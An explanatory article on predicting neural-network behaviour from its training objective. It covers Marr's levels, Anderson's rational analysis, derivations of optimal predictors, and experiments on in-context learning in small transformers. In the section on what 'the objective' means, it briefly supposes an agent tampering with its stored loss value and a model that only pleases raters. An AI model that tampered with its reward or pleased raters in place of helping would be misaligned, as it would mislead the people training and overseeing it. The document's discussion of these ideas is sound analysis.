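# Explaining neural networks by their training objective

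## What does it mean to explain a network by its training objective?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers choose a training objective, which is a quantity on which the network should score well, and run an automatic procedure that adjusts the weights until the score is good. An objective-level explanation is a prediction of what the trained network will do, based on what an optimal solution to the objective would do, without referring to the network's internals. A mechanistic explanation instead describes how the parts and computations inside the network produce its behaviour.

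Psychologists and neuroscientists explained systems by their goals and tasks for decades before anyone explained language models this way. They too studied systems whose inner workings were hard to observe. Much of the current vocabulary comes from two of them, David Marr and John R. Anderson.

### Weights, losses and training

Software first converts a text or an image into numbers. The network multiplies these by weights, sums the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sums and passes the results to another, similar layer, often through dozens of layers. Engineers decide in advance how many layers there are and how they connect, and this layout is called the architecture. Modern language models use an architecture called the transformer, in which an operation named attention lets the processing of each word draw on the words before it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller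 and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "bat", whose internal description may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

A loss is a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. A reward grows as the output gets better. The training objective is the loss or reward averaged over the training distribution, which is the source of examples on which engineers measure it during training. If w stands for all the weights together and ℓ(w, x) for the loss on an example x, then training tries to make

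L(w) = E[ℓ(w, x)], with x drawn from D,

as small as it can, where D is the training distribution and E is the average over it. In practice engineers hold only a finite sample from D.

Training usually lowers the loss L by gradient descent, which computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, a toy network with one weight, w, outputs w times its input. The input is 2, the right answer is 6, and the loss is the squared error. With w = 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss is −16, so the loss falls as w rises. Raising w by 0.1 times the size of the slope brings it to 2.6, which gives an output of 5.2 and a loss of 0.64. A few more steps bring w close to 3. Training a language model repeats this process with billions of weights and a new batch of examples at each step.

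In its first and longest phase of training, a language model learns to predict what comes next in passages of text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Embers of autoregression*. The model reads the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary (strictly, to every token, which may be only part of a word). After "I wrote a" it should give "letter" a high probability and "waffle" a low one. The training program then adjusts the weights so that the word that actually came next would get a higher probability another time. The usual penalty is the log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word. If the probability was 0.25, the loss is about 1.39; if it was 0.01, the loss is about 4.61.

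A model trained to predict text from the Internet practises many tasks. It practises summarising when it predicts what follows "In summary", and arithmetic when it predicts what follows "17 + 34 =". This is how McCoy and colleagues explain why a single model picks up skills that once required separate systems.

Developers then continue with post-training, using examples of good answers and rewards. Keller and Eisenmann describe instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests and suitable replies; reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely; and further training that gets the model to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. A current model has therefore had several training objectives in succession, on different distributions. McCoy and colleagues analysed only text prediction, which takes up much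 more of the training than instruction tuning does. They conjectured that it also shapes the model more. That was reasonable in 2024 but looks less so now. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the scientists behind the International AI Safety Report observe that capability improvements increasingly come from post-training.

### The case for starting from the objective

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that an analyst can begin with the training objective, which people understand well, and reason from it towards the behaviour, which they understand much less. People chose the objective and wrote it down, whereas hardly anyone can say what one weight among billions contributes. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording go further, suggesting that a short recipe of objective, architecture and learning rule may be the most compact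 understanding of a network that anyone will get.

McCoy and colleagues add a practical reason, which is that the training objective helps testers choose informative tests. People can use a language model for almost any task, and testers cannot try them all. Tests designed for humans tend to reveal what the models share with humans. Considering the objective points testers to weaknesses that someone testing humans would not think to look for.

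Two things weaken the case. First, as Ku and colleagues mention, companies keep the training data and weights of many leading systems private. An outsider can write down the log loss but cannot inspect the distribution over which the developer averaged it, which is half of the objective. Second, even someone with full access could state the problem without knowing its solution. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody has derived perfect play from them. Keller and Eisenmann note that language models show many capabilities and behaviours that researchers fail to predict from the objective, training data and architecture together.

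### Marr's three levels

Marr, a vision neuroscientist, thought his field had spent too much effort on neurons and too little on the problem they solve. In *Vision* (1982), he compared researchers who look only at neurons to explain perception with someone who hopes to learn how birds fly from their feathers alone. The shapes of feathers and wings make sense once one knows some aerodynamics.

He explained his alternative with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level one says what the register computes and why. It adds. The reason lies in what people expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, splitting them into two piles should not change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr claimed that these conditions define addition, which is therefore the right operation for the job. (Strictly, they leave some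 room. A register that wrapped round to zero on reaching 1,000 would satisfy all four, so even a tidy list of requirements can admit a function that nobody had in mind.)

The algorithmic level covers how the register adds, meaning the notation it uses for numbers and the procedure that turns the inputs into the output. It might store numbers in decimal, add the rightmost digits first and carry. A binary register would reach the same total by different steps. The implementation level covers the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register, though the two have nothing physical in common.

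Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely", and his own research is an example. In 1976, he and Tomaso Poggio published an algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes. They concluded from perceptual experiments that the brain does not use it and published another in 1979, but they did not change their account of the problem the brain solves.

Ku and colleagues apply Marr's scheme to language models. They place the training objective and its ideal solution at the computational level, the model's processes and representations (the patterns of internal activity that inputs produce) at the algorithmic level, and the artificial neurons and their circuits at the implementation level. An objective-level explanation therefore works at the top level, and mechanistic explanations work at the two below. A successful explanation at the top level does not by itself show how the lower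 levels work. Several commentators insisted on this in a recent *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* exchange about language models as models of human language. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) reports their view that a match in behaviour does not justify any conclusion about the algorithm. Marr's other illustration was a bottle of gas, which physicists describe by temperature and pressure without an equation for each particle. Whether this comparison with thermodynamics suits neural networks depends on conditions that do not arise with the cash register.

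According to *Marr on Computational-Level Theories* (2022), the "why" in Marr's scheme shows that a function the system computes is appropriate to its task. We already know that a cash register adds, but the analyst often doesn't know what function a trained network computes. Borrowing Marr's vocabulary tends to obscure this difference. For the network, the analyst starts with the "why", namely that training pushed the loss down, and infers the "what" from it. The less successful the training was, the less reliable that inference is.

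### Anderson's rational analysis

Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, turned this kind of inference into a method. In *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991) he asked whether one could predict human thinking by assuming that it is an optimal response to the demands of the environment. The predictions were to come from the statistics of the environment, with no assumed structure of the mind. He called the method rational analysis, and his entry on it in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* (2025) gives six steps:

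1. Specify precisely the goals of the cognitive system.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which the system is adapted.
3. Make only minimal assumptions about its computational limits.
4. Derive the behaviour that would be optimal given the goals, the environment and the limits.
5. Check the predictions against the published experiments.
6. If they are off, revise and repeat.

Memory was one of Anderson's two most developed cases. He asked when a memory ought to be available, given how often and how recently a person has needed it, whereas a mechanistic psychologist would describe the processes that determine how quickly it becomes available. To find out what people need to remember, he and Lael Schooler used *New York Times* headlines, treating each word as a demand on the reader to remember what it refers to. The pattern of demands resembled the one that his formal model assumed,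 and it led to predictions that qualitatively matched the main effects in human memory.

Those headlines were a reply to critics, among them Herbert Simon, who objected that rational analysts make up an environment to fit the data and then claim that behaviour is optimal for it. Step 6 makes this abuse easy. It is easier to avoid with a neural network than with a person, because the network's environment consists of files that someone chose and stored. A researcher who has those files can settle steps 1 and 2 before looking at the network's behaviour, but could still adjust step 3 afterwards.

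McCoy and colleagues explicitly map Anderson's goal to the training task, his environment to the training distribution, and his computational limits to the architecture. For a language model, these are next-word prediction, Internet text and the transformer. They also stress that the original purpose leaves traces when people use the model for other things, such as writing computer code. They compare this to the human spine, which evolution adapted from a body plan for four legs, with back pain as one result.

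Besides its architecture, a real network is limited by the number of examples and the amount of computation used to train it, and gradient descent may stop at weights that are not the best available. Simon asked economists to consider similar limits in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes his proposal to replace perfect rationality with behaviour compatible with the information and computing capacity that an organism actually has. Which behaviour is optimal depends on which limits the analyst includes, so two researchers can agree on the loss and the data and still predict different behaviour.

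### Four things that "the objective" can mean

People who argue about a network's objective may mean any of four things. A hospital system that warns staff when a patient is about to get worse can illustrate the differences. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) discuss such a system in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, and we add the assumption that engineers train it on past patient records.

The objective can mean the loss as written. For a network that predicts whether patients will deteriorate, that might be the log loss on whether each patient in the records deteriorated within two days. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, distinguishes the loss as a mathematical function, which one can prove theorems about, from the physical computations that run during training and change the weights. The two can differ if, for example, the code has a bug.

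Explaining a network by its training objective can also mean explaining it by the best behavior achievable with limited data and computation, rather than by a formula. Here, that behavior is the best forecasts this architecture could extract from these records with this much computing. Somebody has to work out what those forecasts are, and the answer may be unwelcome. For example, if doctors ordered a certain test mainly when they were already worried, the best forecaster would treat the order itself as a sign of danger.

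The training objective also differs from what the designers wanted. Hamrick and Mohamed say the hospital system's goal is better outcomes for patients, and they ask whether its predictions would leave staff enough time to act. A system that repeats the doctors' own worries could reach a low loss without helping anyone. Turner would like people to stop calling a loss "aligned with" a goal, because the phrase can mean too many things. Saying that a loss is aligned with writing good novels might mean that only a good novel can achieve a low loss, or that training on the loss will produce a model that writes good novels, and neither claim guarantees the other.

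Finally, the objective can mean what the network itself pursues, if it pursues anything. The hospital system, which outputs probabilities, probably pursues nothing. The question is more relevant to an agent that chooses actions over many steps, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between treating a thing as designed and treating it as having goals helps to determine when it applies. Turner points out that "the agent wants to minimise its loss" is still ambiguous. The agent might care about keeping the stored loss value low, or it might care about making predictions that come true. It would have a reason to tamper with the stored value only if it cared about the value itself.

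Because one word covers all these meanings, arguments can shift between them unnoticed. Hamrick and Mohamed put two of the meanings on Marr's computational level without noting the difference. The goal of an agent trained on Atari video games is to maximise reward, which is the objective as written, while the goal of the hospital system is what its designers hope for. Yet their discussion of the Atari agent shows why the distinction is useful. Critics had complained that the agent does not really know what a paddle or a ball is. Hamrick and Mohamed answer that its goal was to maximise reward, not to learn about objects. Someone who cares about objects can ask for a different objective or argue that the network's design is poor at representing them, and these two complaints have different remedies.

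More often, people move too quickly from the loss function to conclusions about what happens inside the network. They argue that because the model only predicts the next word, nothing sophisticated can be happening in it. Keller and Eisenmann reply that survival and reproduction are simple objectives too, and that evolution under them produced territorial defence and social bonds.

The opposite error is to infer a model's goal from its designers' intentions. When developers train a model to be helpful, they reward answers that raters mark as helpful. People conclude that the model wants to help, but a model whose only goal was to please raters could have earned the same reward on every training example.

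## What would an optimal solution to the objective do?

For most objectives, as with chess, nobody can write down the optimal solution. Text prediction and the usual form of reward training are exceptions. A few lines of algebra give their optimal solutions, assuming that the model can output any probabilities and that training finds the best ones. The algebra describes only the outputs, so it applies to any predictor, not just transformers.

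### The lowest possible log loss

Suppose that after a certain opening the next word in the training distribution is "letter" 70% of the time and "poem" 30% of the time. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has the lowest possible expected log loss, which is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204, or about 0.611. A model that gives 0.9 and 0.1 instead has a loss of 0.105 when the word is "letter" but 2.303 when it is "poem", so its expected loss is 0.765. A model that gives "letter" a probability of 1 has an infinite expected loss.

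To see why, let p(x) be the true probability of a whole text x under the training distribution, and q(x) the probability that the model gives it. Adding and subtracting log p(x) splits the expected log loss into two terms:

E[−log q(x)] = E[−log p(x)] + E[log(p(x)/q(x))], with x drawn from p.

The first term is the entropy of the data. It measures how unpredictable the text is, and no change to the weights affects it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL(p‖q), which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative. This follows from the inequality log u ≤ u − 1, which holds for every positive u, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = q(x)/p(x) gives

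−KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(q(x)/p(x)) ≤ Σ (q(x) − p(x)) ≤ 0,

where the sums run over the texts that can occur. Both inequalities become equalities only if q(x) = p(x) for every text. In the example, the entropy is 0.611 and the bolder model's divergence is the remaining 0.154.

Language models predict one token at a time, but this changes little. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The divergence therefore splits into one term per position:

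KL(p‖q) = Σₙ E[KL(p(· | x₁…xₙ₋₁) ‖ q(· | x₁…xₙ₋₁))].

None of these terms can be negative, so their total is zero only if every term is zero. An optimal model therefore gives each possible next token its true conditional probability after every beginning that the training distribution can produce. If 30% of the training texts that share a beginning go on to repeat a popular mistake, the optimal model gives that mistake a probability of 30% after that beginning.

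### Sequences from hidden tasks

If the data have hidden causes, predicting the true conditional probability can require much more than a table of word frequencies. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) considered training sequences that a program generates in two steps. The program first draws a task θ from a prior P(θ), which gives the probability of each task, and then draws a sequence from P(x | θ). For example, the task might be a bent coin and the sequence a series of flips. The network sees the flips but is never told which coin produced them.

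Because the loss depends only on the sequence, the true probability of a sequence is the average over tasks,

p(x) = Σ P(θ) P(x | θ), summed over θ.

An optimal model has to match this mixture. Dividing the probability of a beginning plus one more token by the probability of the beginning gives its next forecast:

p(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁) = Σ P(θ | x₁…xₙ₋₁) P(xₙ | θ, x₁…xₙ₋₁).

The optimal forecast is an average of the forecasts under each task, weighted by how probable the task is given the tokens so far. This average is called the posterior predictive. The weight P(θ | x₁…xₙ₋₁) is the task's posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the tokens so far under that task. The training objective does not include Bayes' rule, but the optimal forecast follows it because that is how conditional probabilities work when the data come from hidden tasks.

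As the sequence goes on, the posterior usually concentrates on the right task, and the forecasts improve while the weights stay fixed. An optimal text predictor would have to show this improvement, called in-context learning, on data of this kind. Its total loss on a sequence exceeds the loss of a forecaster who knew the true task θ* by at most log(1/P(θ*)). This follows from taking logarithms of p(x) ≥ P(θ*)P(x | θ*), which holds because the mixture contains the true task as one of its terms. With two equally likely tasks, the bound is log 2, or one bit, however long the sequence is.

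*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier models as implicitly trained on samples from an unknown, rich distribution of data generators. An optimal solution exists in that case too, but nobody can calculate it as they can for coins, because web text doesn't come with a list of tasks and a prior.

### One prompt, two optimal answers

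*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) uses a prompt of 32 coin flips with 5 ones and 27 zeros. What probability should an optimal model give to the next flip being a one?

Suppose first that every training sequence came from a new coin, with a bias (its probability of producing a one) drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The posterior density of the bias θ is then proportional to θ⁵(1 − θ)²⁷. This is a Beta(6, 28) distribution, whose mean is 6/34, or about 0.176. In general, the posterior mean is the number of ones plus one, divided by the number of flips plus two.

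Suppose instead that training contained only two coins, equally likely, with biases 0.1 and 0.5. The first produces the prompt with probability 0.1⁵ × 0.9²⁷, about 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, and the second with probability 0.5³², about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The first coin is therefore about 2,500 times as likely as the second, and its posterior probability is 0.9996. The forecast is 0.9996 × 0.1 + 0.0004 × 0.5, or about 0.100.

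Both models minimise the same log loss and receive the same prompt, differing only in their training distributions. Neither forecast equals the observed frequency of 5/32, or about 0.156. The uniform prior moves the forecast slightly towards one half, while the two-coin prior lowers it to the closer of the two possible coin biases.

The order of the flips makes no difference to either optimum, so each optimum should give the same forecast for every prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros. One can test this prediction without knowing the biases, as long as each sequence came from a single coin.

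One can also measure how much a prior helps or hurts prediction. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, compared Bayesian predictors on coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the predictor whose prior allowed only these two biases had a total loss about 2.29 bits lower than the one with a uniform prior. Most of that advantage comes early, because the predictor with a uniform prior also estimates the bias well after a few hundred flips.

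### The memorizing and generalizing predictors

The two coin forecasts are examples of a more general distinction. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) draws a fixed number D of training tasks from a wide distribution of possible tasks. In one setting, each task is an urn holding several types of ball, in proportions that vary from urn to urn. Each training sequence comes from one of the D urns, chosen at random. An urn with two types of ball is equivalent to a coin.

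The memorizing predictor is the Bayesian predictor whose prior contains only the D tasks seen in training, so its forecast is the posterior predictive summed over those tasks. The generalizing predictor is the Bayesian predictor whose prior is the wider distribution from which the D tasks came, so its forecast averages over every task that could have been drawn. For urns of m types with uniformly distributed proportions, it adds one to the count of each type and m to the total, which for m = 2 is the coin rule above. "Memorizing" refers to tasks here, since Aswadi and colleagues generate new sequences at every training step.

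If the coins with biases 0.1 and 0.5 were two draws from the uniform distribution, the memorizing predictor forecasts 0.100 and the generalizing predictor forecasts 0.176. The memorizing predictor is the optimum of the training objective, since every training sequence comes from one of the two coins, but it can fail badly on a new coin. Given a long series of flips from a coin of bias 0.3, it assigns more and more probability to the 0.5 coin, because 0.5 fits the flips better than 0.1 does. Its forecast settles at 0.5, while the generalizing predictor's forecast approaches 0.3.

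How much this matters depends on D. With thousands of training coins spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two predictors would give almost the same forecast on nearly every prompt, and an optimal solution would predict new coins well. With two training coins, a model that predicted new coins well would be departing from the optimum. Wurgaft et al. and Aswadi et al. both report that transformers sometimes depart from it in this direction.

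The optimum also limits what a user can achieve by prompting. Genewein and colleagues consider a predictor trained on coins whose biases are uniformly distributed. A long enough prompt in which a fifth of the flips are ones will make it predict as if it had been trained only on coins with bias 0.2. But no series of flips will make it behave as though the next coin were equally likely to have bias 0.2 or 0.8, because its posterior is always a Beta distribution with at most one peak, and the desired prior has two. A user would have to change the optimal predictor's weights to get that behaviour.

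### Reward with a penalty for drifting

Post-training often replaces the text to be predicted with a reward r(y) for each answer y. For example, a second model that predicts people's preferences may supply the reward, or a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct. The usual objective also has a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the language model as it was before this stage. If π(y) is the reference model's probability of answer y to a given prompt, and q(y) the new model's, training tries to maximise

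J(q) = E[r(y)] − β KL(q‖π), with y drawn from q.

The positive number β sets the price of drifting. To find the best q, write out the divergence and put both terms under a single sum:

J(q) = −β Σ q(y) log( q(y) / (π(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ).

The expression π(y) exp(r(y)/β) would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Call its sum Z, and let p*(y) = π(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Then

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖p*).

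The first term doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is zero only at q = p*, by the same inequality as before. An optimal model therefore gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). Dymetman (2026) sets out this proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the result has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

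Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. The first earns a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, the second answer's weight is 0.1 × e², or about 0.739, and the first answer's weight is 0.9. The second answer's optimal probability is therefore 0.739/1.639, or about 0.45. With β = 0.1, the second answer's weight is 0.1 × e¹⁰, or about 2,203, and its optimal probability is over 0.999.

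At β = 0.5, the optimal model still gives the unrewarded answer more often than the rewarded one. Always giving the rewarded answer would earn the full reward of 1 but incur a drift penalty of 0.5 × log 10, about 1.15, for a total of −0.15. Staying at the reference model would score 0.10, while the optimum scores about 0.25. Even perfect training on this objective would therefore not produce a model that always does whatever earns the most reward.

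The effect of a given β depends on the reward and the reference model. Dymetman calculates the β needed for 90% of a model's answers to be correct when correct answers earn a reward of 1 and others earn 0. A reference model that is right 10% of the time needs a β of about 0.23, one that is right half the time needs about 0.45, and one that is already right 90% of the time needs no reward training.

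The formula also implies that an optimal model can lack variety. If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factor multiplies both equally, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the reference model. If one correct solution was 60 times as likely as another under the reference model, it is still 60 times as likely under the optimal model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that, with equal rewards or a weak penalty, the target distribution tends to concentrate on few answers. A tuned model that repeats itself may therefore be doing what the objective requires.

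Direct preference optimization trains on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, without fitting a separate reward model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that this method has the same optimum, under its assumptions about how preferences arise. Some developers of reasoning models have dropped the drift penalty, so the formula no longer holds for their models.

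### What an optimum leaves open

The divergence in text prediction weights each beginning by how often it occurs in the training distribution. If a beginning never occurs, the model's predictions after it don't affect the loss. For example, if every training coin either always gave one or always gave zero, a prompt of a one followed by a zero would have probability zero under both kinds of coin, and Bayes' rule would give zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

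The objective also barely constrains a network's forecasts on very rare inputs. With the coins of bias 0.1 and 0.5, the optimal forecast after 32 ones in a row is 0.5, since only the fair coin could plausibly have produced them. But only about one training sequence in 8.6 billion starts with such a run, so a network that forecast 0.99 there would have an expected loss only about 0.0000000002 higher. Ortega and colleagues raise the same problem for sequences longer than any in training, where accuracy depends on how the network generalises. In reward training, the derivation applies to one prompt at a time, and the objective averages over only the training prompts, so it doesn't determine the answers to any others.

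Some objectives have many optima even on the training inputs. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that when answers are simply right or wrong and there is no penalty for drifting from the reference model, every distribution over the right answers earns the same reward. Adding even a tiny penalty leaves only one optimum. As the penalty's weight β approaches zero, this optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed and its right answers in their original proportions.

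Training may also fall short of the optimum because data, computation and gradient descent are all limited. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* distinguishes these shortfalls from a difference caused by the objective itself. If a tuned model's answers vary less than people's, more data and better training may shrink part of the gap, but another part would remain even in a perfectly trained model.

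Dymetman worked through an example small enough to compute exactly. A model writes three tokens, each from a vocabulary of three, so there are 27 possible sequences. A sequence counts as correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27. With a small β, the ideal optimum spreads nearly all its probability over those nine. Dymetman then restricted the model so that its third token could depend only on its second, and trained it by gradient ascent. At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.01, it put 99.6% on just one of them.

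The restriction accounts for only part of this collapse, although Dymetman attributes the collapse to it. If a restricted model is always correct, its second token must determine both the third and the matching first, so it can use at most three of the nine sequences. Using all three would earn the same reward as using one and would keep the model closer to the reference, so it would score higher. The restriction therefore explains the fall from nine sequences to three, and gradient ascent must explain the fall from three to one. Dymetman found that gradient ascent could also lead to collapse at small β without the restriction, when the model could represent the ideal optimum. Starting from the solution for a moderate β, instead of from the reference model, substantially reduced the problem.

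## How well does optimality predict small transformers on known tasks?

Researchers who generate their own training data know the tasks and the prior, so they can calculate the optimal forecasts and compare them with a trained transformer's. Several groups have done this since 2023 with coins, urns, regression problems and random chains of symbols. Their networks are tiny by current standards, but the comparison is exact, and it can count against an objective-level explanation, as it did in one of the earlier experiments.

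### Regression with a limited number of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to do linear regression from examples in the input. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. Each example has a list x of eight random numbers and a target y, which is w₁x₁ + … + w₈x₈ plus noise. The network reads up to 16 examples of one task and predicts each target before seeing it. All the training sequences came from a fixed set of M tasks, each drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over all possible w.

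The loss is squared error, so the optimal forecast is the mean of the posterior predictive. The memorizing predictor averages the M training tasks, weighting each in proportion to exp(−S/(2σ²)), where S is the task's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the noise variance. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls the estimate of w towards zero.

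As with the coins, the memorizing predictor converges to the training task that best fits the examples, even when the task is new, while ridge regression approaches the correct w.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorizing predictor. They did almost as well as possible on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks they moved towards ridge regression. The memorizing predictor also approaches ridge regression as the number of tasks grows, but the transformers did so with far fewer tasks.

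More training on the same tasks should bring a network closer to the memorizing predictor, which has the lowest possible training loss. Raventós and colleagues tested this by doubling and quadrupling the number of training sequences without adding tasks. Up to a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), more training did bring the network closer to the memorizing predictor. Above the threshold, it brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though ridge regression has a higher training loss. A smaller network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, which did not change when the network was trained four times as long.

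The network may have memorized the training tasks, but only imprecisely because there were so many. To test this, the researchers spread each training task in the memorizing predictor's prior over a small range of similar tasks, and chose the width of the range that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better on new tasks than this predictor. They concluded that Bayesian inference on the training distribution cannot fully explain what the networks learned. Above the threshold, someone who knew only the loss and the data would have predicted the wrong behaviour on new tasks.

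### Generalizing first, memorizing later

The answer also depends on the stage of training. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) followed two-layer transformers through training on the same kind of regression problem. Networks with at most 128 training tasks ended up close to the memorizing predictor, and networks with 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression. But with between 16 and 128 tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the networks lost their ability to handle new tasks. Madhur Panwar and colleagues had noticed this pattern earlier.

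That a network should end up memorizing is no surprise, since memorizing gives the lower loss. What needs explaining is why it generalizes first. Carroll and colleagues drew on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights can give the same behaviour. For a Bayesian learner that has seen n examples, the theory scores each solution by approximately

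n × loss + λ × log n,

and the learner prefers the solution with the lower score (which physicists would call a free energy). The number λ measures complexity and is roughly the number of weights that the solution effectively uses. As n grows, it outpaces log n, so a simple solution with a higher loss can win early and lose later. With very few tasks, the memorizing solution is both simpler and more accurate, and training goes straight to it. With very many, it is much more complex and only slightly more accurate, so the learner would need an enormous amount of data to prefer it.

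To estimate λ, the researchers measured how much the loss rises on average when the weights move slightly away from their trained values. For networks that memorized, λ grew with the number of tasks and exceeded the value for ridge regression at about the point where the temporary generalization began to appear. The researchers did not expect λ to stop growing above 32 tasks, as it did. They suspect that those networks only partly matched the memorizing predictor.

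The theory also predicts that a Bayesian learner will always eventually abandon ridge regression, but the networks above the threshold never did. Carroll and colleagues don't settle why, but they list several possible reasons, including too little capacity, too little training, and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning.

### A formula for the switch

Wurgaft and colleagues turned the same trade-off into a formula that predicts a network's individual forecasts. Their rational analysis assumes that the network behaves optimally under two limits on how it learns.

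They trained transformers in three settings: predicting the next ball from the urns, linear regression, and classification. In classification, the network reads a list of items labeled 0 or 1, followed by an unlabeled item that is a noisy copy of one earlier in the list. The memorizing predictor compares the unlabeled item with every item in the training set, while the generalizing predictor compares it only with the items in the list. In each setting, the number of training tasks D ranged from 4 to 4,096.

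The formula mixes the two predictors' forecasts, M and G:

forecast = p × M + (1 − p) × G, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

The weight p is the probability that a Bayesian learner would give to the memorizing predictor, and η is the logarithm of the odds in its favour. After N steps of training on D tasks,

η(N, D) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D).

The loss gap ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training distribution. ΔK is the complexity gap, and α and γ are constants.

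The loss term comes from adding up evidence. Each training sequence favours the memorizing predictor by ΔL on average, so an ideal learner's log-odds would rise in proportion to N. Networks learn less efficiently. The excess of their loss over its final value typically shrinks as a power law, 1/N^α, so later steps contribute less than earlier ones. Adding up 1/n^α over N steps gives a total that grows like N^(1−α). Wurgaft and colleagues take this total, scaled by a constant γ, as the number of examples from which the network has effectively learned.

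The complexity term comes from a bias towards simple solutions. The researchers assume that, before any data, a predictor Q has a probability proportional to 2^(−K^β), where K is the length of the shortest computer program that implements Q. The constant β adjusts for how hard it is for a transformer to implement complex programs. Taking logarithms gives ΔK = log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), where K_M and K_G are the program lengths for the memorizing and generalizing predictors. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the researchers compressed the Python code for each predictor, along with any stored tables, and used the size of the smallest file. Only the memorizing predictor's file grows with D, because it has to store all D tasks.

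As a made-up example, let γ = 1, α = 0.5, the loss gap be 0.05 and the complexity gap be 10. The two predictors have equal weight when 0.05 × √N = 10, or N = 40,000 steps. At 10,000 steps, η is −5 and the memorizing predictor has a weight of 0.7%. At 90,000 steps, η is 5 and its weight is 99.3%. Doubling the complexity gap to 20 moves the point of equal weight to 160,000 steps. Adding tasks raises the complexity gap and shrinks the loss gap, because the two predictors become more alike. If the loss gap halved as well, the point of equal weight would move to 640,000 steps.

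### How well the formula fits

The researchers summarized each set of experiments in a map, with training steps along one axis and the number of tasks along the other. They made 72 maps, varying the length of the sequences, the dimension of the tasks and the width of the networks. For each map they chose the formula's three parameters, α, β and γ, so that its forecasts best matched the network's on 80% of the grid, and they kept the other 20% for checking. An earlier method by Core Francisco Park and colleagues fits the mixing weights separately at every point, so it would need more than 900 numbers instead of three for many of these maps.

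Across the maps, the mean R-squared between the formula's forecasts and the network's was 0.97 in regression (1 would be a perfect match). The mean agreement in classification was 0.92, and the mean rank correlation for the urns was 0.97. These figures probably overstate the formula's accuracy somewhat, because after enough examples of a training task, both predictors settle on the right answer and any mixture of them fits well. The formula's success in predicting the mixture itself is stronger evidence. The researchers measured how far each network lay between the generalizing and memorizing predictors, and this correlated with the predicted weight at 0.98 or higher in all three settings, although they had not fitted the formula to that measure.

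Wider networks memorized more. In the formula, this appears as a smaller β, which fell exponentially with width. Raventós and colleagues had similarly found that adding depth or width to their smaller network raised the number of tasks needed before ridge regression became the better description of its behavior.

Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

N* = (ΔK(D)/(γ ΔL(D)))^(1/(1−α)).

As D grows, ΔK grows and ΔL shrinks. Because the exponent is also greater than 1, the formula predicts that the switch time grows faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on the urns, which needed long runs of 2 million steps for 256 tasks and 10 million for 512. They also lowered the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) during training, which they had found brings networks closer to the formula. The switch times did grow faster than the number of tasks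 and mostly followed the predicted curve. The last two came later than predicted, which they attribute to the falling learning rate losing its effect over very long runs.

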